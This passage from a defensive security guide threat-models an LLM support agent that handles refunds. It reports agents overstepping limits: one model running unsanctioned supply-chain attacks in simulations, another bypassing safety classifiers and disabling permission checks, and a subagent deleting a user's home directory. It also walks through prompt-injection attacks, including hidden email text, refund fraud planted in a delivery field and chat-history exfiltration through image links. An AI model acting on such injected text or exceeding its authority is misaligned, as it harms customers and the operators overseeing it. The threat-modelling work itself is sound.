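At 2% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Lower rates buy time but don't remove the problem:

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. In the test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, without safeguards. Independent attempts would have reached 79% after eight tries. Some of the test's scenarios were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so many of the later attempts targeted the nearly impossible ones. An average of 2% could likewise mean that attacks always succeed in two scenarios out of every 100 and never in the other 98. Repetition would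 then gain the attacker nothing, and the formula would greatly overstate the danger.

The formula can also understate the attacker's chance of success. It assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, but attackers learn from the replies they read and from each other. Once somebody finds an email that gets a refund from the support agent, other people can copy it, and it may work nearly every time until the retailer notices. The average success rate across all the emails that testers tried would then be of little use to the retailer.

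### Results for the models of 2026

The best models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Across 19 scenarios, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 14% for Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero when attackers had 100 attempts.

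Later models have continued the trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes that model as the company's most robust to date on an external test of indirect injection. Outsiders built these benchmarks, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic published the results for its own models.

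Developers' own tests support the same conclusion. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed the system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) describes a similar gap between the two in an earlier model.

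The support agent reads strangers' emails, so the indirect figure is the relevant one. It implies a failure rate of 2.87%, at which 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The two companies used different attacks on different tasks, so their figures don't show that GPT-6 Sol is seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5. A company choosing a model can start from these figures but should then run its own test.

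Cheaper models attempt unauthorised actions much more often. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test in which he counted how often each of 27 models did so. The average was 60.3% for 12 models priced for heavy use and 18.9% for 15 flagships. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the generation before Gemini 4, never attempted the action, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it 98% of the time. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, attempted it every time.

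Individual models varied widely around the averages. Some flagships had high rates, so paying more doesn't guarantee a robust model. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and a different choice of models could have made it larger or smaller. But the spread from 0% to 98% within one company's product line is hard to explain by chance.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

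Testers supply the attacks themselves, so their success rates don't measure how often real people will try. There is good evidence that real products have been vulnerable. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. An attacker could use indirect injection to extract data without the user doing anything. Nasr and colleagues note that people regularly use social media to share successful attacks on leading models. Neither source provides a count of hostile emails, which the retailer would need to estimate its losses.

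If one in 10,000 emails to the invented support agent contained a serious injection attempt, the agent would receive one a day. About ten a year would succeed at a failure rate of 2.87%, and roughly one every three years at 0.1%. If the agent became known as an easy source of refunds, attempts could rise a hundredfold within a week, which no benchmark would have predicted.

### The case for dropping the assumption

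A sceptic could reasonably argue that these results make the assumption outdated. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that protected models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the leading models surpassed long ago. A model that withstands nearly all attempts by professional attackers may well be harder to fool than the employee it replaces. On this view, the retailer should buy the best model and spend the rest of its security budget elsewhere.

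Injection now usually fails against the best models, so a design that assumes every hostile email will probably succeed would waste effort. But tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. In July 2026, *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* described an attack tailored to Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool. When the user asked only for a summary of a software project that contained a simple description file, the agent could end up running a stranger's code without asking. The attack was far from reliable. In ten experiments, the agent looked closely at the code and refused to run it in two, and safety classifiers reacted in four. The researcher thought Fable 5 was probably more robust than Opus 4.8. Ten experiments are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an attack can still work against a model with a very low attack success rate on benchmarks.

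The retailer may also not be using the best model. With 10,000 emails a day, it has a good reason to choose a cheap one, though Mellafe Zuvic infers this from prices and has no data on what companies run. Even a company that pays for a flagship model may not always get it, because Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback.

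The model behind a product also changes over time, and a new version can be worse in some respects. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests its new models refuse, after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. Although Mythos 5.1 had a record result on injection, Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, which is a weakness in a support agent.

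Resistance to injection also doesn't protect against a model that goes wrong without an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was told only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In 29.2% of the simulations, it attacked outside software projects that nobody had authorised it to touch (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity, and hacking exercises have little in common with customer service, so the retailer shouldn't expect a failure rate close to 29%.

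Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, which is closer to ordinary work. It found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. If the same ceiling applied to the support agent, and it produced one response per email, there could still be almost one such case a day.

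So the assumption is still needed for the support agent, because it can issue refunds and read customers' orders, and the retailer can't verify that the remaining failure rate is low enough to ignore.

### How low would the rate have to be?

For a low-stakes product, the assumption may not be worth the effort. If an operator expects *N* hostile attempts a year and can accept *m* successes, the highest acceptable success rate is *m*/*N*. Suppose the retailer also runs a chatbot that suggests gifts from the public catalogue. It has no tools, no memory and no access to customer data, so the worst likely outcome is an embarrassing reply. If the retailer expects 1,000 hostile attempts a year and can accept ten embarrassing replies, a success rate of 1% is low enough.

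The retailer also has to show that the rate is that low. If *n* independent attempts all fail, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. For the chatbot, 300 failed attempts would be enough. The attempts need to be adaptive attacks on the model and prompt that customers will use, and 300 rewordings of one trick don't count as 300 independent attempts. The retailer should repeat the test when it changes the model.

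The same calculation is much less encouraging for the support agent. If it also faces 1,000 attempts a year, and the retailer will accept one successful attack every ten years, attacks must succeed less than 0.01% of the time. Showing that would take about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. Fable 5's rate of 0.41% on coding tasks is about 40 times that limit, although most dishonest customers are less skilled than Anthropic's testers.

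A rate of 1% is acceptable for the gift chatbot only because a compromised model could do so little through it. If the retailer later connects the chatbot to customers' order histories to improve its suggestions, the retailer must reassess the acceptable rate.

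## Drawing the system and deciding which parts to trust

The invented support agent has many more connections than the gift chatbot. Before deciding which to restrict, the retailer has to list the product's parts, draw how text and requests move through them, and decide which ones to trust.

### The inventory

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) recommends starting with what the team wants to protect, and then describing the system as it really operates, since design documents tend to simplify it. For the support agent, the inventory might look like this:

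| Item | What the retailer records | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Refund money, customer data, correct advice, customers' trust, the computing bill | Nobody looks for threats to something that isn't on the list |
| Sources of text | Emails and attachments, help articles, order records, notes, tool results | Anyone who can write to a source can try to give the model instructions |
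| Prompt assembly | The code that fetches, converts, shortens and joins these texts | It determines what the model reads and whether anyone can still tell where a passage came from |
| Memory | What the software saves, and in which later sessions it reappears | A saved note can outlast the email behind it |
| Tools and credentials | Each function, its arguments and the account it runs under | These set the limits of what a compromised model can do |
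| Model and data provenance | Supplier, version, file format, fine-tuning examples | Someone may have tampered with the model before the retailer got it |
| Consumers of the output | Customers' mail programs, staff screens, other software | Text that is harmless to a person can be harmful to a program |
| Approvers | Who approves, what they see, and how the software enforces their decision | People can't catch a problem that their screen doesn't show |
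| Other agents | What each one has read and what it can ask for | Their requests may pass on a stranger's instructions |

Besides data, Microsoft counts users' safety and their trust in the answers as assets, and thinks teams often protect these too little. The support agent could endanger a customer by telling them to keep using a faulty kettle, even if the retailer paid no refund. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the computing bill, which an attacker can run up by sending an agent into a loop or making it write very long answers. Microsoft also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. The retailer might rule out refunds to any card other than the one used for the purchase.

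The credential behind a tool matters more than the tool's name. A function called "look up order" might use an account that can read one customer's orders or everyone's. NCC Group, a security firm that tests such products, recommends in *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* that the software pass along the current user's login session and fill in arguments such as the user's ID, so that the model can't choose them. An email comes with no login session, and a sender's address is easy to forge, so the retailer's inventory should include how the product matches an email to a customer.

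Provenance records help the retailer find out whether a change in the agent's behaviour followed a change of model. They should include the file format because a model's files can contain malicious code.

Teams can easily overlook whatever receives the model's output. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024) describes an attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in which a document told the model to include an image from the attacker's website in its answer and to write the chat history into the image's address. A browser that fetches such an image sends the history to the attacker, even though the model makes no tool call. A staff screen that displays the support agent's draft replies could leak data the same way.

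For approvals, NCC Group recommends a confirmation step that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a button in the ordinary interface. The information the approver reads shouldn't depend on the agent either. If a manager sees only the model's summary of a refund case, a compromised model can write a convincing but false one. The amount and the order details should come directly from the order records.

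### Prompt assembly as a security boundary

Microsoft calls the prompt assembly pipeline "a first-class security boundary" and argues that assumptions about trust build up unnoticed as software retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses text. It says many teams see more failures in the gaps between components, where everyone assumes a control is in place and nobody enforces it, than at the obvious boundaries. Microsoft gives no counts to support this, but the support agent has several such gaps.

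When an email arrives, a program called the prompt builder converts it from a formatted page to plain text. This turns hidden white text into ordinary text, so the model reads a sentence that an employee looking at the original email wouldn't see. The prompt builder then shortens the email if necessary, adds help articles and notes, and combines everything. Any of these steps can lose the information about who wrote which passage.

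nccdavid describes two ways the joining can go wrong. Suppose the prompt builder puts each customer detail on its own line. A customer who manages to enter a line break in his name, followed by "Account type: staff", has given the model what looks like an extra field. The other problem is length, because some systems ignore whatever exceeds the model's maximum input. If the retailer repeats its rules after the email as a precaution, an attacker could send an email long enough to push them out.

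The prompt builder is also the last component that handles each passage separately. If the retailer wants a later check to depend on who wrote a passage, the prompt builder has to record each passage's author and pass that record on outside the prompt, where the model can't change it.

### The support agent's diagram

In this version of the diagram, the retailer's conventional software is inside the trust boundary. That includes the mail program, the prompt builder, the help articles, the order records and the tool runner, which carries out tool calls. The customers, the model, its supplier, the notes and the payments service are outside.

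| Flow | What passes | Who can write or influence it | Crosses the trust boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to mail program | Email and attachments, including hidden text | Anyone who has the address | Yes |
| Mail program to prompt builder | The text of the email | The sender | No |
| Help articles to prompt builder | The article on damaged goods | Support staff, and anyone who takes over a staff account | No |
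| Order records to prompt builder, through the tool runner | Items, prices, dates, delivery instructions | The shop's software, and customers for names and delivery instructions | No |
| Notes to prompt builder | Earlier notes about the customer | The model, and so anyone whose email it was reading | Yes |
| Prompt builder to model | The system prompt and all of the above | The retailer's developers and everyone above | Yes |
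| Model to tool runner | Tool calls | Everyone above, and the model's supplier | Yes |
| Tool runner to payments service | A refund request with the retailer's credential | The tool runner, using an order number and amount from the model | Yes |
| Model to notes | A note for future sessions | The same people as for tool calls | No, both are outside |
| Model to customer, through the mail program | The reply | The same people as for tool calls | Yes, on the way in and on the way out |
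| Supplier to model | Weights and new versions | The supplier, and anyone who got text into the training data | No, both are outside |

The third column is more useful than the fourth. The email moves from the mail program to the prompt builder without crossing a boundary, but a stranger still wrote it. The order records are a less obvious case because they sit in the retailer's own database and most of the fields come from its own software, but a customer wrote the delivery instructions. An instruction to the model in that field would work as well as one in an email, and would reach the model in the result of a tool call.

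The notes create a loop because the model may base a new note on an old one. If the retailer keeps a separate file for each customer, a hostile note affects only later sessions about that customer. If it instead keeps notes by product, such as a list of known faults in a coffee machine, one customer's text can reach the model while it is helping someone else. nccdavid calls this persistent world corruption.

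### Where to put the model

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose compromise would defeat its security. Security engineers try to keep it small because every component in it has to work correctly. Published threat models differ on whether it should include a language model.

Mellafe Zuvic puts the tools and the software that runs them inside the application's trust boundary and the model outside. He treats the model as an untrusted program that reads text and proposes actions. His attacker controls content but can't change the code, the tools or the policy. A designer who follows him has to check every tool call that can change something. The policy used for these checks must be one that the model had no part in writing, even months before launch. The designer also has to trust the software that runs the tools, so a bug there could defeat the other protections.

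In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat a model in the cloud as a possible "fully cooperating attacker". In their system, TACIT, the agent writes small programs instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler rejects any program that could send classified data somewhere it shouldn't go. That includes the model's own conversation, because the text there goes to the model's supplier.

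That last point would change the support agent a lot. In Mellafe Zuvic's arrangement, the retailer can show the model a customer's name and address and then check what it does. If the model is an attacker, showing it the address is already a leak. The retailer would have to give the model placeholders and have conventional software fill in the details afterwards.

In TACIT, Odersky and colleagues still trust the compiler, their library, the software that runs the approved programs and, optionally, a second model on the company's own computers that can read classified text. An instruction hidden in that text might fool the second model, but that model has no tools, so the damage would be a bad answer. Hostile text can also influence the main model, because TACIT blocks only actions that the agent has no permission to take.

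Dehghantanha seems to treat the model as both untrusted and trusted. The survey calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and tells operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction it receives. But the survey also puts the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, along with the software that runs tools, the credential store and the company's private document index.

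These positions conflict for any single security goal. Suppose the goal is that no refund exceeds what the customer paid. If software checks each refund against the order records, a tampered model can't defeat the goal, so its weights are outside the trusted computing base. If a tampered model could defeat the goal, its weights are part of the trusted computing base, which means the retailer is trusting the model.

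The survey's position makes sense if the retailer draws up a separate trusted computing base for each goal. No software checks whether the agent's advice about a kettle is correct, so the weights and the system prompt belong in the base for that goal. The retailer should also protect them from tampering even when it has other checks, since a backdoor is hard to find later. But it can protect a component without relying on it, and a single list for the whole system obscures that difference.

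A milder assumption is also common. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats the user as trusted, outside content as untrusted, and the model as "honest but vulnerable": it never intends to break the rules but may mistake malicious content for instructions. These assumptions suit a personal assistant reading web pages for its owner, but not the support agent, whose users are strangers. They also leave out backdoors and models that break rules to reach a goal.

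For refunds, Mellafe Zuvic's placement is probably the retailer's best choice. The trusted computing base would then consist of the tool runner, the refund rules and the accounts that can change them, the credentials, the order records, the code that matches emails to customers, and the payments service. It would also include the prompt builder if any check relies on the builder's record of who wrote what. To protect customer data, the retailer has to decide whether it trusts the model's supplier to see that data. If it does, the supplier belongs in the base for that goal. If not, the retailer needs something like TACIT.

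### Giving the model the privileges of the people it reads

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The retailer wouldn't give a member of the public access to its refund system, so it shouldn't give that access to a model reading the public's emails.

A prompt usually contains text from several people. NCC Group says that the model should then have the trust level of the least trusted author. This works if the authors can be ranked, but two customers can't be, since each can see her own orders and not the other's. A more general version allows only the actions that every author could have taken:

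$$P_{\text{model}} = P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \cdots \cap P_n$$

Here *P*ᵢ is the set of actions available to whoever wrote passage *i*. If the prompt contains emails from two customers, the model can't look up either customer's orders.

David C and NCC Group support the rule with a logical argument but offer no measurements. If software enforces the rule, a successful injection gives an attacker no new powers, because even a model that follows every injected instruction can do only what the attacker could already do himself. This depends on the system correctly identifying who wrote the text the model reads.

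*A customer's email.* The customer with the cracked $340 coffee machine can see her own orders and ask for a refund, but she can't issue one herself. Applied strictly, the rule removes the model's refund tool as soon as the model reads her email. The support agent's whole job is reading such emails, so it could never issue a refund.

The retailer can get around this by asking what it would let the customer do on a self-service web page, with no employee or model involved. It might let any customer claim up to $50 for a damaged item, paid to the original card. The model could then issue refunds on the same terms while reading her email. For anything larger, it could only submit a request for a person or other software to decide. By this test, a $2,000 limit is far too high unless the retailer would let every customer claim that much on the web page. If the retailer hasn't confirmed who sent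 the email, the model should have only a stranger's privileges and shouldn't see any orders.

When the model reads the staff-written article on damaged goods, its privileges drop to those of the people who can edit the article. These might be support staff who can view any order but can't change the refund rules. Public read access doesn't matter, because only writing to the article can influence the model. If the article quotes a customer's review, that customer counts as one of its writers. When the prompt contains both the article and the email, the customer's lower privileges apply, and the article can't raise them again.

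The model wrote the note while reading the customer's email, so the customer may have influenced every word, even though the note may look like internal data because the retailer stores it. NCC Group describes trust as flowing downstream. If one model reads untrusted text and a second model reads the first model's output, the second has the same trust level as the first. The note therefore needs a label with the customer's identity, and that label carries over to any summary the model later makes of it.

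The label makes no difference in the same customer's next session, because her new email already limits the model to her privileges. But suppose a manager, who can pay any customer, asks the agent to go through the week's complaints and issue goodwill payments. If one note reads "claims from this customer need no checking", that text enters the model's prompt along with the manager's request. Under the rule, the model loses the power to make payments as soon as the software loads the labelled note. Without the label, the model would keep that power while reading the note.

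The rule offers less protection when everything in the prompt comes from trusted people, because the model keeps high privileges and could still misuse them through a backdoor or a plain error. The rule can also make a product much less useful. NCC Group suggests separating the work so that a model with access to privileged tools never reads untrusted text.

### Requests from other agents

The retailer might try to follow that advice by using two agents, one that reads emails and another that issues refunds at the first one's request. The second agent never sees an email, but if the first can write its requests in free text, a customer can still get instructions to the second through the first. In that case, the second agent should have no more privileges than the customer.

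An experiment from July 2025 suggested that models are especially bad at this. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to get agents to run a command that installs malware. They put the command in a message from the user, in hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent that had retrieved such a document. An attack succeeded if the malware connected to the attackers' machine.

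Of 17 models, 7 ran the command when it came from the user, 9 when it came from a document, and 14 when it came from another agent. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ran it only when it came from another agent. The researchers concluded that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ran the command when it came from the user or a document but refused it from another agent.

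A revised version of the study weakens that conclusion. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six wordings on 18 models and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. By this measure, 17 models were vulnerable to the user's message, 15 to the document and all 18 to the other agent. With more attempts, a direct message worked on nearly every model, which made it hard to detect a special weakness towards other agents. The system prompts also differed, and the second agent's included a statement that other agents would call on it to complete operations, which may have encouraged it to comply.

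In a further test, the researchers used three of the same models and kept the source of the request the same, but replaced the second agent's general command tool. When the new tool could only check whether a computer was reachable, none of the second agents ran the malware. When it was a file-search tool with an option to run commands, all three did.

All of these models are at least a year and a half old and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so the 100% figure isn't an estimate for a product built today. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 and found no consistent tendency to trust a named source. In the tasks, a message might say that someone had approved an expense when a hidden record showed otherwise. Claude Sonnet 5 never acted on the false messages, and Llama 4 Maverick acted on 98.3% of them, whether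 or not the message presented the sender's identity as verified. For Nemotron 3 Super, a verified identity reduced the rate from 50% to zero, but irrelevant data in the same format raised it to 83.3%.

In a separate experiment, the sender had a verified identity and delegated authority to approve. Claude acted on this sender's false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often than on unsigned false claims. The rate for true claims rose by a similar amount, so the credentials made Claude more willing to act but no better at identifying false claims.

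For the diagram, the most useful part of this study is its separation of three questions: who can send a message, who can authorise an action, and who can carry it out. A single arrow from one agent to another can easily suggest all three. Zhu and colleagues also define an "authority cut", the smallest number of approvers an attacker must compromise to get valid approval for a false claim:

$$\kappa(x) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_x} |Q|$$

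𝒬ₓ is the collection of groups that can approve action *x*, and |*Q*| is the number of people or services in a group. If any one manager can approve a refund above $2,000, the cut is 1. If the retailer requires two of its three managers, the cut is 2, provided the managers have separate credentials and don't approve unsupported claims. Two managers who share a password count as one, and if both rely on the model's summary, they could approve the same false claim without anyone stealing a password.

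Even without an attacker, agents that delegate work to each other can exceed the authority the user gave them. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

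Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval. For example, an agent may be asked to prepare a batch of payments but not issue them. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When supervisors passed work down to other agents, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. Adding levels also added agents and handoffs, so the researchers don't attribute the increase to depth alone. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1%, but they completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised teams.

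They also compared two ways of tracking permission. Checking each action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for every model configuration and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a set of permissions from agent to agent blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required. If the retailer's diagram includes several agents, it should therefore show the original request going to the component that checks actions without passing through the agents in between.

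Splitting a task among agents can also hide its purpose from them. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to agents that control a web browser. GPT-4o completed 10% of them as a single agent, 7% in a group where every agent saw the full request, and 38% when a coordinator divided the work between two specialists that each saw only their own part. GPT-5.4 completed 3% or less in every arrangement. The ranking of arrangements changed for tasks that involved writing code, so the retailer can't tell from a diagram which one is safest. It can at least record what each agent sees, since a refund agent that receives only an order number and an amount can't notice that the customer's story makes no sense.

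### Common drawing errors

Most mistakes in these diagrams come from leaving something out or combining things that should be separate.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One circle for the model and the software around it | No arrow represents a tool call, so there is nowhere to mark a check |
| One arrow labelled "prompt" | Nobody can answer the question of who wrote a given passage |
| A trust boundary that follows the company's network | The model is inside because the retailer runs it on its own servers, and no line separates it from the refund tool |
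| Internal data marked as trusted | The order records include delivery instructions written by customers |
| Notes with no writer, or with only "the system" as their writer | A false claim keeps returning after staff have deleted the email it came from |
| One credential for everything | The payments log lists every refund under the same account, whoever asked for it |
| An approver whose only input comes from the model | The approval screen shows a summary but not the order |
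| Output that stops at the customer | Logs, staff screens and reporting tools read the replies, but the diagram doesn't include them |

A team can find many of these errors by comparing the diagram with the running product. It can take the full text of a few real prompts, including some from sessions with saved notes and tool results, and trace every passage to an arrow on the diagram and a writer. It can also trace a few refunds back from the payments log to the account that sent each request and the text that led to it. If a passage or account is missing from the diagram, the team should add it before using the diagram to look for threats.

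## Listing what can go wrong: the frameworks compared

Once the retailer has a diagram, its team can start listing threats. A framework is useful at this step because it can prompt the team to look for threats it would otherwise forget. Sorting the threats afterwards matters much less. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) writes that he intends his new framework for language models "as prompts, rather than categories".

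A team that goes through a checklist one component at a time can miss the threats Hernan and colleagues warned about, which appear only in combination. Suppose the retailer's team notes that customers can write anything in the delivery instructions, that the model reads the order records, and that the tool runner accepts any refund amount up to $2,000. Each looks minor alone, but together they let a customer place a cheap order with an instruction to the model in the delivery field, send an innocent email about the order a week later, and collect $2,000.

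*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports a similar pattern from an automated scan of an example agent. Four medium-severity findings each concerned data that passed unchecked between two components. A busy team might have put off all four. Together, they showed an unchecked path from the user's message through the model to the database. A team should also trace whole paths from each outside party to each asset, whichever framework it chooses.

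### STRIDE with a language model in the diagram

A 2025 healthcare case study gives a good idea of what the original STRIDE covers. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi modelled a chatbot that answers medical questions from patients and doctors, using patient records and outside reference sources. Their diagram has 5 outside parties, 33 data flows, 7 processes, 4 data stores and 8 trust boundaries. Pairing each element with the STRIDE categories that apply to it gives 167 combinations. For lack of space, the paper works through only one element of each type, which accounts for 15 combinations.

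They drew the model as a process because drawing it as a data store would have ruled out spoofing and elevation of privilege. They add that if they had used a supplier's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an outside party, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The retailer probably does use a supplier's model, but it shouldn't follow them here, because a team that applied the rule mechanically would overlook tampering and elevation of privilege at the model, which is where prompt injection usually appears. It is safer to draw the model as a process and put it outside the trust boundary.

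Nagaraja and Bahsi found these threats at the model: fake model updates, impersonation of the component that sends prompts, direct and indirect injection, altered logs, leaks of patient data, output containing scripts that run in a patient's browser, floods of complex queries, and access controls weak enough for an attacker to change the model's parameters. They found them by using STRIDE with a catalogue of attacks on AI, which they assembled from MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP list (both described below). STRIDE's six categories helped them search systematically, but they needed the catalogue to know what attackers do to models.

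They left training data poisoning to the supplier's contract and excluded over-reliance because "we assume the LLM outputs to be trustworthy". This is the wrong approach for a team that assumes breach. A contract might determine who pays for the damage from a poisoned model, but it won't stop the model from issuing refunds. STRIDE allowed these exclusions but didn't require them.

#### STRIDE-AI and its test

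Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, rewrite the six categories for AI systems:

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records what users type |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a backdoor through the training data |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | Nobody can trace a harmful output because someone turned off the logs |
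| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reveal patients' data from its training |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt persuades the model to ignore its safety training |

The new meanings are narrower than the old ones. A team that used only the middle column might not ask who can alter an order record or forge a customer's address, so adding these threats to STRIDE is better than replacing the original categories with them. The framework also includes a six-phase process: defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, testing by attack, and reporting. A web tool guides an auditor through the phases in order.

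Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz report that their approach reduced attack success from 80% to 15%. They built a chatbot on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each prompt three times. They counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its job, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content. They then removed formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to separate it from the instructions. Success rates for the five kinds of attack, which had ranged from 70% to 90%, fell to between 10% and 20%.

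This result measures the effect of the two changes, not of the framework. Other teams already use both techniques, and the study doesn't compare STRIDE-AI with plain STRIDE or with no framework at all. The study also used a fixed set of prompts. Spotlighting, which likewise marks untrusted text, did well against fixed attacks but badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones. The percentages must be rounded, since 85% of 30 runs would be 25.5. In the paper's main example of a successful attack, the chatbot announces that it has made an angry customer an administrator and prints a list of passwords. The paper mentions no tool that could have done either, so the model may have made up both the promotion and the passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that testing one small model in a sandbox gives little evidence about other systems.

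*Graph of Effort* (2025) mentions an earlier method also called STRIDE-AI, so readers may need to check which one a source refers to. Another extension, *ASTRIDE* (2025), adds a category for attacks specific to agents and uses AI models to read the diagram and list the threats automatically.

### PHANTOM-B

Shostack keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole and adds eight prompts for the parts that involve a language model. The initials spell PHANTOM-B:

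- Prompt injection: how could someone get instructions into the input? Shostack imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a grandmother who found it better to approve claims outside the policy.
- Hallucination: what happens if the output conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense more often than the team expected?
- Anthropomorphization: is the team treating the model as a person, for instance by expecting guilt to restrain it?
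- Non-explainability: when does the operator have to justify an output, and to whom? The model's own explanation doesn't count, because it may be plausible without being accurate.
- Training issues: what if the training data was bad, by accident or because someone poisoned it? A company that uses somebody else's model can't change the data, but it can choose another model.
- Over-reliance: which decisions does the model make, and what does it control? One of Shostack's students called a model's diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries, soon after the class had discussed why they matter.
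- Missing security engineering: has the team done the ordinary security work?
- Biases: what biases does the model have, and are they acceptable for this use?

PHANTOM-B is for companies that use models, not those that train them. It omits defences because Shostack thinks they change faster than the threats and that other guides cover them well. Some of his supporting remarks are out of date. For example, he calls language models "shockingly bad at math", which is no longer true of the leading ones. But a model that is excellent at maths can still quote a returns policy that doesn't exist, so the framework's prompt to look for such errors is still useful.

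### MAESTRO

MAESTRO takes the opposite approach and covers the entire system around an agent. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It divides the system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

| Layer | Some of the threats | Where it applies in the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Backdoors, poisoned training data, theft of the model | The supplier's model |
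| 2. Data operations | Altered data, malicious content in retrieval | Help articles, order records, notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in a software library, weak input checks | The prompt builder and tool runner |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised servers, lateral movement | The machines that run the software |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Falsified monitoring data, private data in logs | Tests, logs and alerts |
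| 6. Security and compliance | AI security tools that miss attacks or break privacy law | An AI fraud filter, if the retailer has one |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Misused tools, manipulated goals, impersonation of agents | Customers, the refund tool, the payments service |

The sixth layer cuts across all the others. MAESTRO lists 50 threats in total. A team using it divides its system into layers, looks for threats within each layer and then between layers, assesses the risks, plans defences, and implements and monitors them. In Huang's example of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), uses that access to corrupt the agent's data (layer 2), and so poisons the next version of the model (layer 1). The separate step for cross-layer threats is MAESTRO's best feature, because teams that work component by component easily skip it.

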